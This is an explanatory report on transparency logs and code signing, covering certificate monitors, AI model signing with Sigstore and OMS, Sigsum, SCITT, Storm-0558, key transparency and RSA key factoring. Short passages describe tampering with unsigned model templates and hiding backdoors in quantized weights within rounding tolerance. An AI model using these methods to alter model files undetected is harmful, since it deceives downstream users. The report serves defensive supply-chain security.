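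In both this case and Fina's, the logs worked as designed. Their entries were public, accurate and permanent, but nobody who could tell that the certificates were false was reading them. Google caught Symantec in days because it was checking the logs and knew which certificates it had requested.

One idea in Google's plans for the new certificates is for authorities to publish the evidence that an applicant controlled the address, so that anyone could verify it. This would probably have exposed Fina at once, since Fina had no such evidence for 1.1.1.1. It might not have helped jabber.ru, where the interceptors controlled the connection and could have produced evidence that looked genuine.

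### What monitors miss

Domain owners can in principle read the logs themselves, but by 2024 that meant downloading about 15 million entries a day, or 85 gigabytes, which is roughly a megabyte every second. Almost everyone therefore relies on a monitoring service, whose alerts are only as reliable as its copy of the logs.

*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic test of certificate monitors. The researchers collected data from 88 logs and asked five monitors for the certificates of 6,000 popular websites, about 3 million certificates in all. None of the five reliably returned every certificate for a website, and for some sites even their combined results were probably incomplete. Browsers could therefore accept a false certificate that is in a log but that no monitor shows to the website's owner.

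Ayer (2023), who founded the company behind the monitor Cert Spotter, says in *Reliability of Monitors* that the researchers were misusing the service in their tests. Ayer concluded this after corresponding with one of them in 2019. The objection is a reason for caution about the Cert Spotter result, but it does not explain the gaps at the other four services.

Researchers in China and the United States have since built a tool that sends the same queries to several monitors and compares the results. In a 52-day trial published in 2024, it checked six monitors on about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates. The differences pointed to 14 possible faults in the monitors' design or programming. Such a comparison can reveal a missed certificate only if at least one of the monitors found it.

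Speed seems to be less of a problem than completeness. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long Censys, a search service for certificates, took to find new entries in the 11 busiest logs. Censys found entries in most logs soon after publication. It took considerably longer for two of Cloudflare's logs, but still stayed within the 24 hours that the logs' operators allow themselves.

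When a monitor reports nothing, its customers can't tell whether there were no new certificates for their domains or the monitor missed one. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes that each time a log adds a batch of certificates, its operator also build a small second tree with the entries in alphabetical order. The parts of each web address are reversed so that all the addresses under one domain are next to each other. Suppose a batch contains com.birch, com.cedar, com.maple and com.willow. The owner of elm.com receives the entries for com.cedar and com.maple, with proofs that they are second and third in the tree. An entry for com.elm would have to come between them, so the owner knows that the batch contains no certificate for elm.com.

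The proofs would total at most about 24 kilobytes a day for each log. The owner would not have to trust the sender, as long as at least one honest party checked that each small tree matched its batch. But the method depends on a feature of the second version of the logging standard, which browsers do not use. It would also do little for a company like Cloudflare, which was already getting more alerts than its staff could read.

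## How are AI model files signed and logged?

Since 2025, publishers of AI models have been able to sign their files in a shared format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), and use free tools to record the signatures in a public log. OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. Using it is voluntary, and most software that runs AI models still loads unsigned files, whereas browsers reject websites whose certificates are not in public logs. Publishers can also use OMS without a log, as the chip maker NVIDIA does.

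### One signature for a whole folder

A large model is usually distributed as a folder of files. Several hold the weights, and others hold the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against signing each file separately. Users would have to collect and check many signatures, and an attacker could combine validly signed files from two versions.

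OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) uses a single signature to cover a manifest, which lists every file's path and hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature goes in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model. To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

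A model's behaviour depends on other files besides its weights. Many models come with a template, the text that software wraps around each user message. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on systems where publishers sign only some of the files, such as the weights. The attacker can then edit a template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole release would block the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs (sites for sharing models), where people treat templates as code they can freely change.

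### From login to log entry

Suppose a start-up wants to publish a translation model and sign it as release@heron.example. It would have to guard an ordinary signing key for years. Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a login.

An employee runs the signing software, which hashes the files, writes the manifest and opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the login, that company issues a token, a short signed statement that the employee controls release@heron.example. The software creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that links the key to the address. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the certificate typically lasts ten minutes, which is so short that Sigstore needs no system for cancelling certificates.

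The software signs the manifest with the secret key, then sends the signature, the certificate and a hash of the signed data to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof. The software discards the secret key and packs everything else into a file, usually named model.sig, which the start-up uploads with the weights.

A user whose software already has Sigstore's public keys can then verify the model without contacting Sigstore. Sigstore's *Overview* explains that the software checks that the signature matches the key in the certificate, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected address and that the signature is in Rekor. The certificate will have expired by then, but a signed timestamp shows that the start-up signed the model during those ten minutes.

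The user also has to supply the expected address, because the software has no default. Someone who copies it from a page an attacker controls gains nothing from the check. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a successful check shows only that someone logged in under that identity at that time, not that this person was entitled to sign or that the file is good.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that companies build signing into the training process. CoSAI explains that an insider could otherwise alter the weights between the end of training and publication. It suggests signing at both points, which would let the company compare the two sets of hashes. Sigstore's developers also want the log to prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name, though a log can only expose such a release afterwards.

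Sigstore's public log does not guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google (2025) gives this as one reason to prefer Sigstore to ordinary keys. The user's software relies on a log checkpoint that came with the model, so it would not detect a split view. It also accepts any file that the right identity has signed and logged, so the start-up could log two sets of weights for the same version and send one of them to a single customer. Both signatures would be public, but the customer's software would not check for the other one.

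Rekor has moved to the cheaper tiled design that certificate logs now use. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the new version was ready for general use and that the main signing programs could read it.

### What signing costs

A hash function such as SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, so extra processors do not speed up the hashing of one huge file. The signing software can therefore cut the file into chunks, C1 to Cn, hash many of them at once and then hash the list of results:

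H(H(C1) || H(C2) || ... || H(Cn))

The default chunk is 1 gigabyte. A 500-gigabyte file gives 500 hashes of 32 bytes each, so the last step hashes only 16,000 bytes. The result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the publisher and the user must use the same method and chunk size.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

| Model | Size (gigabytes) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
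|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.03 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.74 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 262.86 | 167.36 | 168.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,275.95 | 1,940.62 | 1,941.23 |

Everything except the hashing took less than a second, and most of that time went to the exchange with Rekor. Verification requires the same hashing, but its other checks are faster because they run offline.

The two smaller models would probably take longer to hash in practice than they did in this test. Llama 3.1 70B is 5.5 times the size of Gemma 7B but took 97 times as long. The machine had 240 gigabytes of memory and could read a model that fitted there much faster than one it had to fetch from disk. It hashed the two Llama models at 1.2 to 1.6 gigabytes a second. At that speed, Gemma 2B would take around ten seconds.

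Hashing adds modest time for a publisher, who does it once per release. In the same tests, saving a one-terabyte file took 69 minutes and hashing it took 13. Users must hash the model again for every check, and CoSAI advises them to check both after downloading a model and just before loading it. A company that often restarts a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would add about half an hour to each start by checking it, even on a machine as powerful as the one tested.

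### A stolen hub account

The table shows what each side would notice if a thief took over the start-up's account on a model hub and replaced the weights with an altered version.

| Protection | What a downloader sees | What the start-up sees |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | A normal download | Nothing, unless someone checks the account's upload history |
| Signature, no log | A failed check, or a valid signature if the thief also has the signing key | Nothing, unless a user reports a failed check |
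| Signature and log | A failed check, or a valid signature if the thief can also log in as the signer | A new log entry in its name if the thief logged in as the signer; otherwise the same as without a log |

Once the start-up signs its models, a thief who has only the hub account can leave the old signature in place, but the check will then fail. The thief can also sign under another name, but this won't fool users who know which name to expect. The thief's best option is to delete the signature and hope that users don't insist on one. Signing therefore protects only users who refuse unsigned files and already know who should have signed, although CoSAI claims that it completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked hub altering a model.

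The signature alone protects the downloader against this thief. The log becomes useful if the thief can also sign as the start-up. Every check by the downloader then succeeds, and the entry in Rekor may be the only evidence of the substitution. The start-up will find that entry only if it watches the log for its own name, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing software, advises.

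Some proposals to make signing easier would also let an account thief sign altered weights. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's hub account as the identity. Publishers would have nothing new to learn, but anyone who stole the account could upload altered weights and receive a valid signature and the hub's "signed" label. Signing under a separate identity before the upload takes more effort, but a thief would then have to break into two accounts.

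### Signatures without a log

OMS does not require Sigstore. Maruseac and colleagues list a bare key, a self-signed certificate, and a company's existing certificate system as alternatives. A company can also run a private copy of Sigstore. These options are meant to let organisations adopt the format without changing how they manage keys.

They give up the public record, so a second set of weights signed for a single customer leaves no trace that anyone else could find.

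NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using a private key and a public certificate. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the steps for users, who download the model, signature and certificate and then compare them. None of these steps involves a log. The signature file's name ends in ".sigstore" only because OMS uses Sigstore's file format.

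The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace the model, signature and certificate, and a first-time user would still see verification succeed. A user who verified the model with a saved copy of the earlier certificate would get an error.

NVIDIA's example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the weights are the ones Meta released.

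### Quantized and fine-tuned models

Many people never run the exact files a model's maker released. Some use quantized versions, in which someone has rounded the weights so the model fits on a smaller machine. For a group of weights with a scale of 0.1, for example, the software can store 0.31 as 3 and read it back as 0.3. Others use fine-tuned versions, which someone has trained further for a particular task.

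Each of these changes produces a file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer matches. The hash cannot show whether the change was harmless rounding or a backdoor. CoSAI therefore asks whoever makes the new version to sign it.

This second signature identifies who made the new file but does not connect it to the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who adds a backdoor while quantizing a model can produce a signature as valid as an honest person's. To confirm that the file comes from the signed weights, someone else has to repeat the quantization and get the same hash.

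In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the quantization. The source material was available for 148 of them, but none described the computer setup in full, including the compiler and the arithmetic settings. Only 19 named the version of the quantization software.

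One of the missing settings decides whether the processor rounds after every step of a calculation or only at the end. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and computes 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding after the multiplication turns 1.69 into 1.7 and gives 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 0.09. A difference this small can change the scale the software picks for a group of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file.

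The score of zero out of 198 overstates the problem, because the GGUF format has no field for the computer setup and no file could have passed that part of the test. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild files from four of the collections. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the files in one popular 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. Changing one compiler setting also made new files identical on every machine they tested, and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. The most widely used quantization software does not use this setting by default.

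Until it does, a checker might accept small differences as rounding. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could use this tolerance to hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change. They recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything that went into it, so that others can repeat the work exactly. An exact match would still not expose malicious source weights, because honest rounding would reproduce the malicious file.

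Adapters also complicate signing. An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that software combines with a model's original weights, sometimes only when the model is running. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a service may assemble several models, adapters and templates on the spot. Each part can have a valid signature even though nobody has signed, or perhaps tested, the combination.

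Sharif has proposed a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force that would link signed records at every stage, from the training data through quantization to the model's answers. It is still one person's draft. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined, including a draft of this kind, required a record of the sample data that guides some quantization.

### Who signs and who checks

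The estimate that under 2% of models on Hugging Face are signed is outdated. It comes from studies in 2023 and 2024, before OMS existed, and concerns an older feature that required publishers to manage their own keys. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main library of Python software, dropped a similar feature in 2023 because few people used it and many signatures could not be verified.

Some publishers on Hugging Face now use the new format. IBM released its Granite 4.0 models in October 2025 and signed all the versions it put on Hugging Face (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check for a Sigstore signature from an IBM address, Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Unlike NVIDIA's method, IBM's uses a log. The address appears to belong to a team, so an unexpected log entry would alert IBM to misuse but not identify the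 employee responsible. IBM still describes the feature as experimental.

OpenSSF's case study lists Kaggle alongside NVIDIA's catalogue as a hub that has integrated OMS, but later describes Kaggle's work as an experiment. "Experiment" seems more accurate, since the details in the case study are all about a prototype.

The tools are also at an early stage. The October 2025 release of the signing software had an "alpha" label, and PyPI (2026) lists Red Hat's own version, released in April 2026, as a preview.

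CoSAI divides adoption into three levels. At the first, a publisher signs its files. At the second, each signature also links to the signatures of the models and data used to build the new model. At the third, signed statements about training and testing allow a company's software to decide automatically which models it may run. The procedures that NVIDIA and IBM give their users cover only the first level.

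Signature checking has made less progress than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies that run models still have to check signatures by hand when they download the files. NVIDIA's software automatically checks for download errors, but verifying the signature takes six more steps, including finding a 64-character profile number.

The closest thing to a browser's automatic check is a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how to set it up. An administrator enters the model's location and the identity that should have signed it, and the add-on verifies the files before the program starts. It covers only programs the administrator has labelled for checking, and it examines files on disk, not the weights the machine later holds in memory.

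## Can a log reveal a stolen or replaced signing key?

A log can reveal the misuse of a stolen signing key if users' software refuses files that have no log entry and the key's owner reads the entries. Otherwise, the thief can avoid the log by distributing unlogged files, or the evidence can go unnoticed in the log for months, as it did for jabber.ru. Logging signatures helps less when an attacker gets users to accept a different public key, and hardly at all when the attacker can change the keys that users' software trusts from the start. Other defences against those attacks are directories where owners can look up the key shown under their name, and rules that require several people to approve a change.

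### A thief with the real key

An early design for Sigsum, a log for signed file hashes, assumes that an attacker has the publisher's signing key and controls the system that distributes the publisher's files. The attacker also controls the log and its key, but not enough of the witnesses that countersign the log's checkpoints. The design counts as secure if a monitor can discover every signed hash that a user's software would accept. A government order can have the same effect as a stolen key. Sigsum's designers cite the FBI's demand that Apple sign special software to unlock an iPhone in the San Bernardino case.

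Suppose a thief copies a start-up's signing key, alters the weights of the start-up's translation model and wants one customer to load them. The customer's software requires a valid signature, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough countersignatures. The thief can make the signature with the stolen key but needs the log to get the inclusion proof and the checkpoint.

1. The thief sends the signed hash to the log.
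2. The log's software checks the signature and adds an entry. As FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a conference talk, explains, the entry holds the file's hash, a hash of the public key and the signature. Together they take up 128 bytes.
3. Witnesses, which check the log at least once a minute, confirm that the new tree extends the old one and countersign its checkpoint.
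4. The thief collects the proof and the countersigned checkpoint and sends them to the customer with the altered weights. The wait for countersignatures can take five to ten minutes.
5. The customer's software checks everything offline and loads the weights.

The attack works, but the log entry is public before the customer's software accepts the file. If the thief doesn't log the file, the software refuses it. If the thief also has the log's key and signs a checkpoint for a private tree, honest witnesses will not have countersigned that checkpoint.

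Sigsum's rule is stricter than the one for web certificates, which browsers accept if a log operator has promised to add them later. The stricter rule causes a delay, and the designers say their log does not suit uses that need a certificate instantly. To discourage spam, the early design also required the key's hash to appear in the public records of a web domain. This would not stop a thief, who could use any domain.

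### What the owner has to watch

The owner's monitor checks the log for new entries with the hash of the owner's public key. A Sigsum entry contains no file name, version or recipient, so the owner can't tell from the entry alone whether the signature was expected. The owner also needs its own list of everything it has signed. If the log holds 13 entries under its key and the list has only 12, someone else has used the key.

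The extra entry shows roughly when the misuse happened, but not who received the file. The log holds only a hash of the altered weights, so the start-up cannot examine them unless it finds a copy. It can stop using the key and warn its customers.

The list has to be kept where the thief cannot edit it, unlike DigiNotar's logs. An insider who can both sign files and add to the list can make a false release look expected, so someone other than the signers should compare the two records.

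Monitoring a log should be easier for most model publishers than monitoring certificates was for Cloudflare, because they release models far less often than Cloudflare gets certificates. A company that also signs its weights at every stage of training, as some security guidance recommends, will have more signatures to check.

The FOSDEM talk presents detection partly as a deterrent, since some attackers will act only if they expect to go unnoticed. Even without identifying the thief, a log entry can make a stolen key useless after one attack, which matters to a spy agency that hoped to use the key for years.

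### Receipts and Microsoft's ledger

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general standard for such logs, called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that accepts signed statements about any product, such as a list of a program's components or the hash of a model. The log's operator checks the signature against a published policy and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that users can check offline.

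Birkholz and colleagues warn that a publisher can register only some of its statements, or none. Users should therefore reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. The standard also lets users' software check the receipt without checking the publisher's signature. This saves work, but anyone who steals the log's key can then forge a receipt and get the software to accept a statement that the publisher never signed.

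Microsoft runs such a log, called Signing Transparency. Microsoft says it is generally available but so far covers only four of the company's own services, including the log itself. None of the four is an AI model. When a Microsoft team releases new software for one of these services, its build system signs a description of the release and submits it to the log. The log's software checks that the signer is allowed to publish for that service, records the entry and returns a receipt.

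These entries contain much more than Sigsum's. Microsoft's examples include the source code version, the build number and measurements, which are hashes of the software that the service runs in secure hardware. An outside auditor can compare the logged measurements with those the running service reports. A thief would have to invent these details or copy them from a real release, which gives an investigator more to check.

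Microsoft argued when it announced the preview version that a thief must either stay out of the log, which would raise suspicion, or leave a permanent record. But staying out raises suspicion only if someone checks for a receipt. Microsoft also suggests looking for unknown signers and signatures made outside working hours. Neither check would catch an insider who signs through the usual system during working hours, so the owner still has to compare each entry with a list of approved releases.

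Microsoft signs the software, operates the log and owns the cloud it runs on. The log relies on secure hardware instead of the witnesses that Sigsum uses. Its key and the policy checks stay inside a protected part of the processor that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who broke this protection might be able to show different people different histories of the log.

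It also acknowledges a risk in how the log recovers from a serious failure. The operator can start a successor from the old log's contents, and a dishonest operator could start it from an earlier point, dropping the latest entries and possibly the evidence of a stolen key. Microsoft advises users to keep their receipts and check that the successor still contains the entries they cover. The victim of a false release would hold a receipt for the missing entry, so a routine check could expose the deletion even if the victim suspected nothing.

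### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, is the fullest official account. It links the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China. The key signed tokens, short statements that a user has logged in, so the hackers could write their own tokens and open mailboxes without a password. They reached accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

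Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had not yet automated the process. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but it also opened government mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts a key was valid for, but the library checked only the signature.

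The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alert used mailbox access records that Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It did not discover until 26 June that the tokens had been signed with the 2016 key and that its login system had not issued them.

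Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories, including that an insider stole it when it was created and that a quantum computer calculated it. In September 2023 the company named a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, as the most probable source. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft still thinks the most likely explanation is that the key left its secure system by mistake and the hackers found it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board objected that the company took six months to publish the correction.

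A public log of the tokens that Microsoft issued would have exposed the hackers only if someone had compared it with the tokens that the mail system accepted. The hackers made their tokens on their own machines and had no reason to log them, so every entry in the log would have been genuine.

The Board recommends making this comparison automatic. The provider records each token it issues, and the mail system checks for that record before opening a mailbox. Google already does this for as many of its tokens as it can. With such a check, Microsoft's mail system could have refused the first forged token, about a month before the State Department raised the alarm. Some providers also put hidden data in their tokens, which a forger may not know to include.

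The Board notes that the lookup cannot protect outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. A public log could in principle protect them if they demanded an inclusion proof with every token. But few people would wait several minutes for a proof when logging in, and even a log of hashes might reveal patterns in when people log in. The lookup also works only if developers build it in, and the mail system's developers had already left out a required check. If hackers controlled the system that issues tokens, their tokens would have valid records, and only the account's owner could recognise a login as false.

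Microsoft's Signing Transparency log does not cover login tokens, and the company has instead concentrated on protecting the keys that sign them. Microsoft reports that it keeps these keys in dedicated hardware and has moved the signing service for consumer accounts to machines that shield their memory from the operator. By November 2025, it had done the same for about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts. A shared library also checks 90% of the business tokens used with Microsoft's own apps, which should make a mistake like the mail developers' less likely. These measures make theft and misuse harder, but they don't give customers a record of the tokens issued in their names.

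### A different public key under the same name

An attacker without the start-up's signing key may still persuade users that a different public key belongs to the start-up. The attacker's signatures then appear in a Sigsum log under a different key hash, which the start-up's monitor does not check. The entries contain no names, so nothing in them identifies the start-up. Sigsum's designers deliberately left this problem to other projects. Sigstore's entries include the signer's identity, so a publisher that searches by name has a better chance of finding a false key.

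Messaging apps have the same problem on a much larger scale. When Alice writes to Bob, her app gets Bob's public key from the company's server. If the server were hacked or the company legally compelled, the server could substitute its own key, read her messages and pass them on to Bob. Alice and Bob could detect this by comparing codes on their phones, but they would have to repeat the check whenever a key changed.

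Key transparency automates the comparison. The company keeps everyone's public keys in a Merkle tree, as in CONIKS, a 2015 design. Hicks explains that CONIKS orders entries by name, whereas certificate logs order them by time. Ordering by name makes it easy to look up one person's key, but a proof that nobody has removed or changed an entry grows in proportion to the directory's size.

The toy arithmetic from the eight-entry log (3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right, keeping the last two digits) shows how to detect a false key. The directory has four entries, for Alice, Carol, Bob and Dan.

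| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | Pairs | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's real key | 25 | 31 | 58 | 16 | 92, 86 | 78 |
| A false key for Bob | 25 | 31 | 61 | 16 | 92, 95 | 41 |

To convince Alice's phone that the false key is Bob's, the server has to show it the root 41. If Bob's phone gets the same root, it looks up its own entry and finds 61 instead of 58. It created the real key, so it can tell that the logged key is false and warn him. If the server shows 41 to Alice and 78 to Bob, both phones' checks succeed, so someone else has to confirm that everyone is getting the same root.

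WhatsApp announced its version of key transparency in 2023. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Lewi and Meunier, 2025) mentions similar plans for Apple's iMessage and for ProtonMail. WhatsApp publishes key changes in numbered batches, each with a new root. Cloudflare, the outside auditor, checks that the batches are in sequence and that no root appears twice, then signs the result.

Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now check Signal's log, and Cloudflare has checked WhatsApp's since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*. Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026), a reseller's summary, dates the Signal announcement to 11 August 2026. Cloudflare sees only cryptographic proofs, without names, phone numbers or public keys, so it can confirm that each update fits the earlier record but not that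 a key belongs to a particular user.

Bob's phone still has to make that judgement, which is harder when keys change for legitimate reasons. If Bob buys a new phone, his app may create a new key. An attacker who registers a phone in Bob's name causes the same kind of change, and Alice can't tell the two apart. Bob's old phone could tell them apart if it still works and is still checking.

A similar directory could help AI publishers. NVIDIA's certificate, for example, comes from the same catalogue as its models, so one intruder could replace both. With an audited directory, NVIDIA could have its software regularly look up the key listed under its name. The directory would have far fewer entries than WhatsApp's, but each publisher would have to run this check itself, whereas a messaging app runs it for its users.

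### Keys that software trusts from the start

All these checks depend on public keys already in the user's software. The table shows what happens in Sigstore, the login-based signing service, if an attacker takes over a party whose keys the software trusts. The last row covers the list of trusted keys.

| Attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the publisher sees in the log |
|---|---|---|
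| The login provider, such as Google | Log in as the publisher and get a valid certificate | An unexpected entry in its name |
| Fulcio, which issues certificates | Issue a certificate in the publisher's name | An unexpected entry in its name |
| The log's signing key | Hide a misused signature in a private tree | Nothing |
| The list of trusted keys in users' software | Replace all the real keys with false ones | Nothing |

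If the log's key is stolen, witnesses can still protect users whose software requires witness countersignatures. The list of trusted keys needs its own protection, because an attacker who can change it can add false witnesses.

Threshold signing provides this by requiring several people to approve a change. In one form, each person holds part of a single key. The toy RSA example at the start used the secret number 7 to sign the digit 2. Two people could instead hold 3 and 4, which add up to 7. One calculates 2³ = 8 and the other calculates 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, the same signature as before. Neither person ever has the whole key. More elaborate schemes let any three of five people sign.

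For lists of trusted keys, it is simpler to give each person a separate key and have users' software count the signatures. Sigstore set up its list this way in 2021, with five keyholders and a requirement that at least three sign. To replace a keyholder, three existing keyholders must sign the new list, so software with an old copy can check the change.

If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three of five are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. The keyholders can also lose two keys and still sign. But the thefts will not be independent if all five people work in one office, keep their keys on the same kind of device or answer to the same court. Threshold signing also doesn't stop three keyholders who agree to approve a false list.

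SCITT makes some of these changes public. Birkholz and colleagues require the log's operator to record in the log itself its acceptance policy and the authorities it trusts, so anyone reading the log can see when the operator starts accepting a new authority.

The standard offers less help if someone steals the log's own key. The operator may then roll the log back to a point before the theft, create a new key and issue new receipts. To outsiders, this can look the same as a dishonest operator deleting inconvenient entries, so old receipts are again the best evidence of what the log used to contain.

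### Forged signatures

If someone breaks a signature algorithm, an attacker can forge signatures without stealing a key. The US agencies' warning of 2 December 2026 has made this possibility more pressing.

A log can still expose forgeries if only the publisher's signature algorithm is broken. The attacker has to log the forged signature before users' software will accept it, and the publisher sees an entry it did not make. A thief with the real key would produce an identical-looking entry, so the publisher would probably search for a break-in first. Similar reports from several unconnected publishers at about the same time would suggest that the algorithm is broken.

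This protection fails if the log and its witnesses use the broken algorithm too. The attacker can then forge the checkpoint and every countersignature without adding anything to the real log. Requiring more witnesses does not help, because the same method breaks all their keys. A list of trusted keys that requires three signatures has the same weakness.

The early Sigsum design allowed only one signature algorithm, Ed25519, because supporting several makes software more complicated and error-prone. Replacing Ed25519 therefore requires a change to the design. SCITT allows other algorithms, though users' software still has to support them. If everything can't move to a new algorithm at once, it makes sense to start with the list of trusted keys, the log and its witnesses. Once users' software requires new signatures for all three, it will accept a forgery of a publisher's old signature only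 if the forgery is recorded in the public log.

A broken signature algorithm also casts doubt on old files, because a forgery made in 2027 can look like a signature from 2025. The log can help because its tree depends only on hashes. If the maker of the users' software saved a root from 2025, an inclusion proof leading to that root shows that the signature existed by then. Publishers would not have to re-sign all their old models, as long as someone reliable had kept the root.

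## What can scanning large collections of signed files and keys find?

Scanning a large collection of keys or files can expose faults that checking one item would miss, such as two unrelated devices whose keys share a secret number. Researchers have used such scans to break hundreds of thousands of badly made keys and to find validly signed malware and test keys in commercial computers. Most of what they found came from accidents or crude attacks. A competent attacker can create a replacement key with no unusual features, and random checks are unlikely to include a file that only one customer receives.

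### Two keys with a common factor

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, like the 33 in the toy example at the start, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret signing number.

Suppose two devices have the public numbers 11,413 and 12,827. Nobody knows a practical way to factor a properly made key of full size, but finding a factor that two keys have in common is easy, even for enormous numbers. Euclid's method is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then keep dividing the last divisor by the last remainder:

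- 12,827 divided by 11,413 leaves 1,414.
- 11,413 divided by 1,414 leaves 101.
- 1,414 divided by 101 leaves 0.

The common factor is 101, so 11,413 is 101 × 113 and 12,827 is 101 × 127. If both public keys use 11 as their second number, anyone who knows these factors can calculate the secret numbers. For the first key, subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results gives 100 × 112 = 11,200. The secret number is 5,091, because 11 × 5,091 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11,200. The same calculation gives 2,291 for the second key.

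Two keys that share a prime would each look sound on their own. A 2,048-bit key uses 1,024-bit primes, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of those, so two keys that share one almost certainly came from faulty software.

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, looked for such pairs among 11.2 million RSA keys, most of which they collected by contacting every public address on the internet. Comparing two keys took 15 millionths of a second, so comparing all of the about 60 trillion pairs would have taken 30 years. They instead used a batch method that compares each key with all the others at once.

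Suppose the collection also contains a third key, 11,021. To test 11,413, the software multiplies the other two keys, which gives 141,366,367, and divides by 11,413. The remainder is 4,949, and Euclid's method shows that 4,949 and 11,413 share the factor 101. The same test on 11,021 finds no common factor, so that key is safe from this attack.

Multiplying all the other numbers together again for every key would be slow, so the software calculates P, the product of all the keys, by combining them in pairs as a Merkle tree combines hashes. It then works back down the tree to find the remainder when P is divided by N² for each key N. Dividing that remainder by N gives the same 4,949 as before. The job took 5.5 hours on one processor core, or 1.3 hours and about $5 on a rented cloud machine.

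The scan broke 16,717 keys. Nearly all belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices, which create their keys when someone first switches them on, before they have gathered enough unpredictable data. Two devices of the same model can then generate the same first prime but different second primes. In one line of IBM management cards, 576 devices used only nine primes, which allow 36 different keys.

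### Later scans

In *Factoring RSA Keys Found in Certificate Transparency Logs*, Raddum and Våge repeated the experiment on a web certificate log and summarised earlier scans. The number of keys broken in 2016 comes from *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (Kilgallin and Vasko, 2019), and the last row of the table comes from *Surveying public keys used on the Internet* (Lenski, 2025).

| Keys collected | Main source | RSA keys | Broken through a shared prime |
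|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Internet scans | 11.2 million | 16,717 |
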